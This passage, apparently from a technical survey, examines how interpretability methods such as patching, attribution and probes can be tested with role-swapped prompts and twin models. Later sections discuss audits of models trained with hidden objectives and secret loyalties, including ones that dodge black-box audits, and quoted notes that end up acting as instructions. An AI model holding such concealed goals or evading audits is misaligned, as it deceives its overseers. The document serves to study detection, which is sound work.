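The last row is the most convincing because the two edits cancelled out, as the hypothesis predicts. If they had only damaged the activations, two edits would have done at least as much harm as one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. The edits also can't have carried the answer, because the vectors were averages over many names and countries, and the researchers applied them to the passage instead of the last token.

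The tags are not just token positions, since the model's answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered its position signals so that the two people appeared to have changed places. The tags also partly carry over between tasks. In passages about three people and their countries, erasing the tags reduced accuracy to chance, about 0.33, and putting back tags from the same task restored it to 0.88. Tags from passages that listed all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31. However, Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task for which models use a different mechanism.

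These results concern which words belong together, but a role-swap pair also depends on each person's role. Ana and Ben are both part of the same act of protecting. If the model gave them the same tag for that reason, swapping their tags would change nothing, and the tag would not reveal who the threat is.

To connect the two cases, a tester could start with sentences that state the roles as attributes, such as "Ana is the person to protect. Ben is the threat." Feng and Steinhardt's method should give a vector that swaps the two roles. The tester could then apply the same vector to the names in "You must protect Ana from Ben" and in "From Ben you must protect Ana". If the vector reversed the model's answer for both sentences, the model would probably be using similar tags for roles inside a sentence.

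### Cells for entities and relations

A tag for each pair is not enough when a text states several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* covers this case with stories about three people or objects, each with four relations. In one story, Brad was born in Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit. The study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 stories in each of five domains.

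At each city's token in a middle layer, a regression predicted one number for the person the city belongs to and another for the relation that connects them. Two to five of the 4,096 dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted in the two main dimensions, the cities form a rough grid with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

The patching experiments tested whether the model uses this grid. In one, the researchers moved a city's activation to 10,000 different points across the plane and recorded how strongly the model favoured that city as the answer to its own question. This preference was strongest when the activation was in the city's own cell and weakened smoothly as it moved away. Changes in the grid's subspace reduced accuracy substantially, while equally strong changes in a random subspace had little or no effect.

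Another experiment tested a more specific prediction. The question had the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. The researchers shifted the relation number at "Perm" by one, which should make the model look for the next relation. The original answer's score fell and the predicted new answer's score rose. A patch that only damaged the model would not have raised the score of that particular answer.

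One of the five domains comes close to role swaps, because people fill every slot. Eric is married to Tara, has a child named Brad, was taught by Jack and works under Nick. But each fact is about Eric, and "taught by" is relation 3 because it comes third. Changing "Eric was taught by Jack" to "Jack was taught by Eric" would again exchange names in a fixed frame. "Jack taught Eric" would be a better test, because it keeps the original roles but reverses the order of the names.

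There is some evidence that the relation numbers don't simply follow word order. When the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people, a regression fitted to either the shuffled or the unshuffled stories still predicted the original numbering well in the other set, with an R² of about 0.8. The study does not establish how a model assigns the numbers when someone's role changes during a text.

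### Patches built from a formula

If roles and fillers have separate vectors, a researcher should be able to calculate a patch without running the model on a second prompt. Zhang and McCoy tried this on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". In the paired prompt, "actor" replaces "linguist".

For ordinary patching, they copied activations from one prompt to the other. For the constructed version, they took a real activation and changed it by the amount that their fitted tensor product code predicts:

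change = W((actor − linguist) ⊗ subject)

W is the fitted matrix that turns the code into the model's activations. They patched each of 14 tokens in every layer and compared how far the two methods shifted the answer. The resulting maps correlated at 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.9999 for GPT-OSS-20B.

These correlations are less informative than they look, partly because the construction starts from a real activation. If that activation came from the prompt under repair, patching it in without the calculated change would do nothing, so a close match with the change added would be evidence for the formula. If it came from the other prompt, patching it in without the change would be an ordinary patch, and the match would be perfect whether or not the formula was any good. Zhang and McCoy's description leaves some doubt about which case applies. They report no run without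 the calculated change and none with a random change of the same size, either of which would resolve this.

The correlation also includes many places where patching has no effect. Zhang and McCoy found that the position where patching has an effect moves from the subject's token in early layers to the last token in late ones. At most other tokens, both methods should score close to zero, and this agreement raises the correlation without testing the formula. Comparing the methods only where ordinary patching has a large effect would be a stricter test.

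Even a perfect result would not show binding, because the prompts replace one participant instead of swapping two. If the model represented only a bag of concepts, replacing "linguist" with "actor" would still change the answer. The model can also complete the prompt without representing roles, since the answer is whichever person the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet.

A role swap would test the formula properly. To turn "the linguist will see the student" into "the student will see the linguist", the change is

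change = W((student − linguist) ⊗ (subject − object))

If the model had only one role for everything, the second bracket and the patch would both be zero. Zhang and McCoy have already fitted the codes needed for this test. The prompt could end with "the one who will see the other is the".

### The dispute over dormant pathways

A subspace patch can produce the predicted answer without changing the part of the model that normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. The first and third units each store the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is therefore disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant: it could affect the output but never varies.

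| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after patching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch uses the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. Unit 1 differs between the two inputs, so the activations differ along this direction, and the patch adds that difference equally to both units. This activates unit 2 and raises the output to 5. The patch looks completely successful, but unit 3, which normally carries the input to the output, still has a value of 1.

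They found something similar in GPT-2 small with the prompts about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. (Removing 100% would make the two names equally likely, so this isn't the normalised effect used above.) Patching the entire MLP activation increased the log-odds by 8%.

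The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Most of the effect had depended on a part with no influence of its own, as in the small network. For a direction in the residual stream, a similar removal reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They conclude that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

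Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a part that does nothing by itself. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with accuracies of about 85% in *Interpretability at Scale*. In their view, the search had failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three that each removed half of the log-odds would together reverse the answer.

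Wu and colleagues also apply the removal test to the small network and find that it wrongly classifies the correct direction, unit 3 alone, as an illusion. The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along only that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. Even then, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. With a single output, only one direction can matter, and the misleading direction reduces to the same vector, so it passes too. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation.

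The GPT-2 result is therefore the better guide for role-swap tests. If patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it, the direction is poor evidence of what the model normally uses. After finding a role direction, a tester should patch the full vector at the same place for comparison, and should prefer the residual stream to the inside of an MLP. As with steering, it also helps to ask about both roles after the edit, including the one that wasn't used to find the direction.

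## Testing attribution

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every place it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components (mainly attention heads and MLPs), so patching each connection for hundreds of role-swap pairs would take millions of runs. Attribution methods avoid most of these runs by estimating all the effects together from gradients, but the results depend heavily on which output score the tester chooses to explain.

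### From patches to gradients

A gradient is a slope. It gives the change in a score, such as the log-odds of "Ana", for each unit of change in an activation. If a component's activation is a on the base prompt and a′ on the source prompt, the estimated effect of patching it is

(a′ − a) × gradient of the score at a

Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for connections. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. Scoring every connection takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

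The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a to a′. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 0, and the score rises one for one with the activation up to 2.5 and then stays flat. Patching would lower the score by 2.5, but the slope at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path between the two prompts. With steps at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −5 × 0.4 = −2, much closer to the true effect of −2.5. EAP-IG blends the two prompts' token vectors and runs the model on each blend, so the prompts need the same number of tokens.

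These scores are still estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared plain EAP with exact patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG does better on many tasks, but Hanna and colleagues found that exact patching sometimes beats it. A tester should therefore confirm the highest-scoring components with exact patching.

### Identical rankings for opposite answers

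An invented model has four components whose outputs add directly to the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into word probabilities, so gradients give each component's contribution exactly. The prompt ends with "The person to protect is".

| Component | "Protect Ana from Ben": Ana | "Protect Ana from Ben": Ben | "Protect Ben from Ana": Ana | "Protect Ben from Ana": Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
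| Expects a name | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Copies the name after "protect" | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Suppresses the name after "from" | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always favours Ana | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The model correctly answers "Ana" to the first prompt and "Ben" to the second. Suppose a researcher attributes each answer's logit to the model's components and ranks them by the size of their contributions, ignoring signs. Both prompts produce the same ranking, with sizes of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, even though the answer has reversed. The top-ranked component has nothing to do with roles, and the component that suppresses the threat's name scores 0.

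Two changes fix this. The researcher can explain the difference between the two logits, always Ana minus Ben, and can use the swapped sentence as the baseline:

| Component | Ana minus Ben, "Protect Ana from Ben" | Ana minus Ben, "Protect Ben from Ana" | Change between the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the name after "protect" | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Suppresses the name after "from" | +1 | −1 | +2 |
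| Always favours Ana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | −2 | +6 |

Taking the difference removes the component that raises both names equally, and the swapped baseline removes the fixed preference for Ana. The remaining scores add up to 6, the full change in the log-odds.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced the idea of explaining why a model predicts a target word instead of a particular alternative. This works for role swaps only if the scores keep their signs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) includes a version that reports the length of the gradient vector for each token. The gradients of "Ana minus Ben" and "Ben minus Ana" point in opposite directions but have the same length, so this version gives the same explanation for either preference.

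The score also has to stay fixed across the pair. *NavBind* (2026), a study of models that navigate by following instructions, compares gradient maps for paired instructions, with each map explaining the correct action for its instruction. The paper acknowledges that this changes both the instruction and the explained action, so a difference between the maps could come from either.

Attribution, like patching, still requires a second word order to distinguish a component that copies the name after "protect" from one that copies the first name.

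### The COMPASS study

The most direct search for role circuits by attribution is COMPASS, a method from Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas's *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2025, revised January 2026). They studied three Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each pair of prompts has the same agent, verb and object but a different preposition. The model should predict a destination such as "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument such as "truck" when "with" replaces "to". The other six roles are source, path, location, time, topic and beneficiary (the person for whom someone does something).

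They kept only pairs where the model's top prediction was right for both prompts, leaving 459 to 1,502 examples per role and model. They then ran EAP-IG with the other prompt in the pair as the baseline and the log-probability of the correct answer alone as the metric. For each role, the circuit was the 200 connections with the largest absolute scores.

In the largest Pythia model, the top 20 components held about 89% to 92% of the attribution within the selected circuit, which had only 31 to 36 components for the main roles. If all the components had been equally important, 20 of them would have held 56% to 65%. The attribution within the circuit is therefore fairly concentrated, but these percentages don't measure how much attribution lay outside the 200 connections.

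Aljaafari and colleagues report limited overlap between the circuits for different roles and conclude that each role has its own circuit. But two attention heads appear in the circuits for seven of the eight roles. These heads may do something that every prompt requires, such as predicting a noun after "the".

Overlap is also a weak test of whether a circuit is specific to its role. A stronger test is to remove one task's circuit and check whether accuracy falls more on that task than on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. When they used EAP-IG to choose heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred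 from one example to the next.

The beneficiary circuit is the most relevant to goals, because the beneficiary is the one an action serves. It is also the only one of the eight circuits in the largest Pythia model that never met the study's criterion for being indispensable, which was that removing the circuit consistently harms performance. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that it is useful but not provably necessary. But the criterion seems unreliable, because the destination circuit met it at step 0, before training could have taught the network anything about destinations.

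The study also reports that the largest Pythia model and Llama share 51% of their most important components, counting the top 30 in each. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained models, so a match between heads means little. Both models have 16 layers with one MLP each. If all 16 MLPs and the input and output were in both lists, those 18 components alone would produce an overlap of 18/42, or 43%.

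### Could a preposition detector explain the result?

A component that makes places more likely after "to the", or tools more likely after "with the", would do well on these prompts without representing who delivered what. Some of the prompts, such as "The driver sent the wall to the", make little sense as events, which suggests that the preposition provides most of the information.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested for this by rewording the prompts for two roles, for example replacing "in the" with "near the" and "with the" with "using the". Faithfulness, the share of the model's accuracy that remains when only the circuit is active, fell from 0.784 to 0.731 for locations and rose from 0.636 to 0.657 for instruments. This is good evidence against a detector for a single preposition, but it doesn't rule out one that responds to several place prepositions, because each new wording also marks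 its role explicitly. A better control would keep the preposition and change the role. Their appendix has a suitable example in "with", which can introduce an instrument ("with the truck") or a companion ("with Mary").

The task also doesn't require binding, because neither answer appears in the prompt and the model never has to track which of two participants fills a role. It only has to predict a noun of the right kind, and the study uses nouns chosen to suit one role much better than the others.

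A true swap would remove both problems. The doctor and lawyer prompts, for example, contain the same words, including both possible answers. The score would be the log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer", with the swapped sentence as the baseline. Averaging each component's scores over active and passive versions, as Dawlah and colleagues do with log-odds, would cancel the score of any component that only copies the first noun.

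### Features for subjects and objects

Attribution has found features related to roles when the score was a difference between two readings. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma could come next if the bill is the object of "signed", and "was" could come next if it is the subject of a new clause. They used integrated gradients to score SAE features in Pythia-70m by the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations.

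Some of the high-scoring features were active on subjects and others on objects, and their scores had opposite signs. When the researchers turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and also changed features for the ends of clauses, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. This is much better evidence than a ranking alone, although the full lists of features reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Features for both readings were often active on the same sentence, so a list that includes "object" does not show which reading the model prefers.

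The sentences give one noun two possible roles rather than exchanging two participants. In a second experiment, the larger Gemma-2-2b could answer most questions about such sentences once they were complete, but the features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its next-word predictions (0% and 0.2% for the two sentence types). Changing the subject and object features made little difference to the answers. A feature that controls how a sentence continues may therefore play no part in the model's answer about who needs protection, so attribution should start from the behaviour the tester cares about.

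### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps between a model's input and output. Its nodes are features, and its edges measure how much one feature contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs on a replacement model, in which more interpretable components replace the MLPs.

The original graphs treat attention as fixed. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token. For "You must protect Ana from Ben. The person to protect is", the graph might show an edge from "Ana" to the answer "Ana". The graph for the swapped sentence would then show an edge from "Ben" to the answer "Ben". Both graphs would be accurate, but neither would explain how the model selected the name.

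Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that this missing step makes the graphs useless for many prompts. To fill it in, they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. They also recorded which heads carry each edge.

Their closest example to a role swap asks Claude 3.5 Haiku in one version whether a banana is yellow, and in the other whether it is red. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer differed slightly between the two graphs, but the differences didn't explain why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The heads carrying the edges did explain it, because one set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped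 the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The same could happen with roles. Both graphs could contain the same features, and the difference could be in where the heads attend. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) separates these possibilities in a task about which object is in which box, using one kind of patch to change what a head copies and another to change where it attends. However, graphs with fixed attention are still in use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, treats attention as a constant when calculating edges.

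As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an attribution graph for a true role swap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues list entity binding as future work.

### From a location to a name

Attribution is most useful for finding where a model computes a distinction, but even the location it finds can depend on the method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

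Attribution and patching can also disagree about the same head. A student's study of GPT-2 small, *implicit vs explicit gender use different circuits*, used prompts such as "Alice gave Bob the book because" and made the comparison prompts by swapping the names. Two heads ranked among the most important under patching, but their direct contributions to the output favoured the wrong pronoun. With only 20 prompts per condition, this is weak evidence about pronouns. The disagreement is still plausible, because direct contributions leave out a head's effects through later components.

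Calling a component a "role head" based only on its high role-swap scores is also risky, because it may have other functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and connected the pieces of long words.

To name who fills a role, an attribution method has to connect the role to a participant. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes features partly by which input tokens influence them, which could supply this connection. Suppose a feature represents being protected. In "You must protect Ana from Ben", its activation should trace back more strongly to "Ana" than to "Ben", and the order should reverse when the names are swapped. The name with the higher attribution would be the method's answer to "who is protected?",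 and the tester could score that answer on whole families, as with any other reader.

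## From roles in a sentence to goals a model holds

A method that returns "Ana" whenever the prompt contains "Protect Ana from Ben" has identified the roles in a sentence. The model may be following that sentence, translating it, or ignoring it because its training favours Ben. To find out whether the method identifies the model's goal, a tester has to compare the method's output with what the model does.

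### Three levels of test

A role-swap test can use a goal the model only reads about, an instruction it acts on, or a goal it acquired in training and that no prompt states.

| Level | Role-swapped pair | Behaviour that gives the correct answer | Where to read activations | Published role-swap tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted goal | A note to translate reads "Protect Ana from Ben" or "Protect Ben from Ana" | The answer to "Whom does the note say to protect?" | The end of the note | Yes |
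| Instruction | The operator's message is one of those two sentences | A later choice that affects both people | The description of that choice, before the options | None found |
| Trained goal | One model trained to favour Ana over Ben, another to favour Ben over Ana | The same choice, with no goal in the prompt | The same place | None found |

Nearly all role-swap results so far, including those of Dawlah and colleagues, belong in the first row. As of early December 2026, the other two rows are proposals, though several studies have tried parts of them.

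The model's behaviour determines which row a test belongs in. If a model starts protecting Ana because a note quoted in a document mentioned protecting her, the note has worked as an instruction. The tester should also give the model the later choice after it reads the quoted notes. If the model treats the notes only as quotations, swapping the names in them shouldn't change its choice.

Chat models mark each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, so a tester can also change the marker while keeping the text the same. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) does this by placing the same text in each kind of message. It also includes a game in which the correct move depends on who wrote a message, although nobody asks the model who wrote it. A role-swap test could likewise put "Protect Ana from Ben" in the operator's message in one prompt and in a quoted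 document in another.

A harder test would include both sentences. Suppose the operator's message and a quoted note each give an instruction to protect either Ana or Ben, which makes four possible prompts. If the model obeys the operator, a method that reads the model's goal should match the operator's message in all four. A method that reads the note instead will be right only in the two prompts where the note agrees with the operator.

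### A choice that affects both people

A model that refuses to give Ben Ana's address may be protecting Ana, or it may never give out addresses. A choice between mirror-image options avoids this problem. For example, suppose Ana and Ben will both be in town tomorrow, and the model can send one message, telling either Ana where Ben will be or Ben where Ana will be. The model would protect either person by warning them about the other. Both options reveal someone's location, so general caution about privacy doesn't favour one over the other. The choice still can't show whether the model is protecting Ana or hindering Ben. On the utility account of helping and hindering, distinguishing those goals requires a situation where they lead to different actions.

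The model may also prefer whichever option comes first. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) controls for this in a study of 12 models that had to write code when the documentation specified one behaviour and the tests another. Each conflict appeared in four versions, which varied both the behaviour each source specified and the order of the sources. A role-swap test can likewise pair each of the two instructions with each order of the two options, and score the four versions as a unit.

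The last token before the model's answer is a poor place to read the goal, because the vector there may already contain the answer. The end of the description is better, because the options haven't appeared yet and the model has no information about which comes first. Reading at the end of the instruction also helps. If the method finds the roles there but not during the later choice, the model may have encoded the instruction without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives a reason to expect such cases, reporting that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

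### A stated goal in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work at the instruction level. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which moved one step at a time through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and told the model to reach the goal square. The paper compares the model's moves with the best possible ones and uses probes to look for a map of the grid in the model's activations.

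Each probe received an activation from the end of the prompt, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was a wall, open, the goal or the model's own position. A probe with a hidden layer classified roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly, while a linear probe got at most 39%. The probe with the hidden layer labelled the goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, but it also gave that label to nearby squares. According to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, only 7% to 30% of the squares it labelled as the goal were actually the goal.

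Arghal and colleagues conclude from a linear probe's low score that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But the low score may be due to the probe's design. The probe could only add a score for the activation to one for the coordinates, so it had the same limit as a linear probe that receives a sentence and a person as separate inputs.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that some mistakes came from a faulty map rather than from the model lacking the goal. However, about 87% of moves were optimal for the real grid, so it explained the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Some wrong moves would also look right on any inaccurate map. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that have random errors of the same size would show how many.

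Two further results affect where to look for a goal. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move, so information about the goal may be harder to find just before the model acts. When the researchers patched single layers at the tokens that the probes read, the model's moves didn't change. Patching changed the moves only when it covered all layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the move. The probes may therefore have found a copy of the map that the model wasn't using.

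The model also sometimes picked up useless keys, which the prompt hadn't asked for. In one set of grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model always collected it. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A probe that correctly located the goal square would not detect this attraction, because it decodes only the stated goal.

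None of these goals involves a second party. "Reach the goal square" has one role to fill, so finding the square is enough to identify the goal. The closest thing to a role swap is a control that exchanged the model's starting square and the goal square, which made no significant difference to performance. A relational version could add two figures, A and B, who both need a key that only the model can reach. One instruction would be "Bring the key to A and keep it from B", and the other would swap A and B. The grid would look the same in both cases, but the model would have to take the key to a different figure, so a probe could locate A, B and the key perfectly without identifying the goal.

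### Finding a trained objective from its topic

Tests of trained goals mostly use objectives about a distinctive topic. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained versions of Mistral and Qwen with one of three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, advocating Ptolemy's epicycles (circles that ancient astronomers used to explain the planets' motions), or bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

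Their atlas is a dictionary of features shared by several reference models. They used it to reconstruct the activations of the model under study, then trained a small SAE on whatever the reconstruction missed. They ranked this SAE's features by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective came first in every run on both models. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together.

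For the dessert brand, the texts that most activated the top feature included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes". The topic words are enough to identify this objective because a model that keeps mentioning a dessert brand is almost certainly promoting it. A reader can infer the relation from world knowledge, as they would on seeing only "protect", "child" and "wolf". The ranking also favours topic words, since the control transcripts aren't about mousse. The model mentioned the brand in the transcripts, so a person could have found the objective by reading them.

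Suppose one model recommends Lunaria over an invented rival, Solara, and another recommends Solara over Lunaria. Both models' transcripts would mention both brands, so the top feature in either model could respond to comparisons of the two desserts. It would then reveal the topic but not which brand the model favours. Suppressing the feature might not reveal the favoured brand either. When Wu and Che suppressed their top features, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of responses to zero, but removing all talk of dessert would stop either recommendation.

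A fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the topic of its training even when it reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). It averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translated that average into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective as agents that could only talk to the models. The paper attributes these traces to a concept that all the training examples share. If every example concerns a conflict between Ana and Ben, a model trained to favour Ana and one trained to favour Ben should therefore have much the same trace.

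### Models trained to favour one party

Some studies have trained models to favour particular parties. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour by chatting with the model, with or without an extra tool.

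Across all the behaviours, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Its best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little overall, and none of the tools that read or changed activations helped the investigator identify the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the target model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

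These models have no counterparts with the opposite loyalty. A tool that returned "Russia" and "foreign policy" would point an investigator towards the right subject, but the same words would fit a model biased against Russia. The scoring is also too lenient for a role-swap test, which should accept only one answer. The investigator made ten predictions and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour, so it could have listed both "favours Ana" and "favours Ben".

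*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained models to favour one politician and confirmed that the behaviour almost never extended to others, but it didn't test methods that read activations.

### Twin models

Twin models would provide the missing counterpart. The tester starts with two copies of one model and a set of conversations in which Ana's and Ben's interests conflict. Each conversation has two possible replies, one favouring Ana and one favouring Ben. The tester trains one copy to prefer the replies that favour Ana and the other to prefer those that favour Ben. Both copies train on the same words, so a method can't tell them apart by topic. The replies should vary in subject and length, and neither name should always come first, so that the copies don't learn some simpler difference between the replies.

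In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) have already trained pairs of models with reversed preferences. In one case, a judge model told to love cats scored lists of numbers. The researchers then trained a "normal" model to prefer the highest-scoring lists over the lowest-scoring ones, and a "swapped" model to prefer the reverse. With direct preference optimisation, a method for training on such comparisons, the normal model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control and the swapped model's fell by 7.9. The training text contained only numbers, with no words about cats. But these two models differ in their attitude towards one thing, and a role-swap test needs twins that differ in whom they favour over whom.

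Twins also let a tester subtract one model's activations from the other's on the same text, which should remove most of what they share, including the topic. A tensor product code leaves (Ana − Ben) ⊗ (favoured − disfavoured), as it does for two role-swapped sentences, while a bag of concepts leaves nothing. The difference might also be hard to find because the models store the preference in their weights and use it only when they have to choose. The tester should therefore compare activations while the models choose between Ana and Ben, as well as on unrelated text.

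Before blaming a method for missing a goal, the tester has to check that training produced the goal. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the *AuditBench* models against criteria set in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The twins' preferences should also be about equally strong, since a method might otherwise do better on one twin simply because that twin's behaviour is more obvious.

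Models that behave alike can still differ in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, by several methods. It kept the strength of each quirk roughly equal across methods, and also trained new models on the outputs of these models. An activation oracle helped identify the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones.

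The twins in each pair should therefore share a training method, and the method should vary across pairs. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, so ten pairs that differ only in data order would be nearly the same as one pair repeated ten times. Mixing unrelated text into the training data doesn't reliably make the test harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this mostly removed the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues found it sometimes made quirks easier to identify.

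### How many models a test needs

Suppose the tester trains ten pairs of twins and tosses a coin to pick one model from each pair. The method must classify each of the ten models as favouring Ana or Ben. Guessing is right half the time, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the probability of guessing at least eight correctly is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%.

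| Models right out of ten | Chance of guessing at least that many |
|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Eight right answers out of ten therefore just miss the usual 5% threshold, and nine meet it. But a method that is right 80% of the time will get nine or more right in only 38% of ten-model tests. With twenty models, 15 right answers are enough, since guessing does that well only 2.1% of the time. The same method will get at least 15 right in about 80% of those tests.

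Using both twins from five pairs would also give ten models, but the answers would no longer be independent. A method might always detect that the twins in a pair differ and then guess which one favours Ana, getting both right or both wrong. It would get at least eight of the ten models right whenever it guessed at least four of the five pairs correctly, which happens 19% of the time (6 in 32). When both twins are used, the unit to count is therefore the pair, for the same reason that the unit for sentences is the family.

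Adding a third person to the training conversations makes a correct guess less likely, just as adding a bystander to a sentence does. If the method has to name both the favoured and the disfavoured person, getting five models out of ten right would be good evidence, because guessing, with a one-in-six chance per model, would get five or more right only 1.5% of the time. The other pass criteria still apply. The original model is a useful control because the method should report no favourite for it.

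### Explanations that predict behaviour

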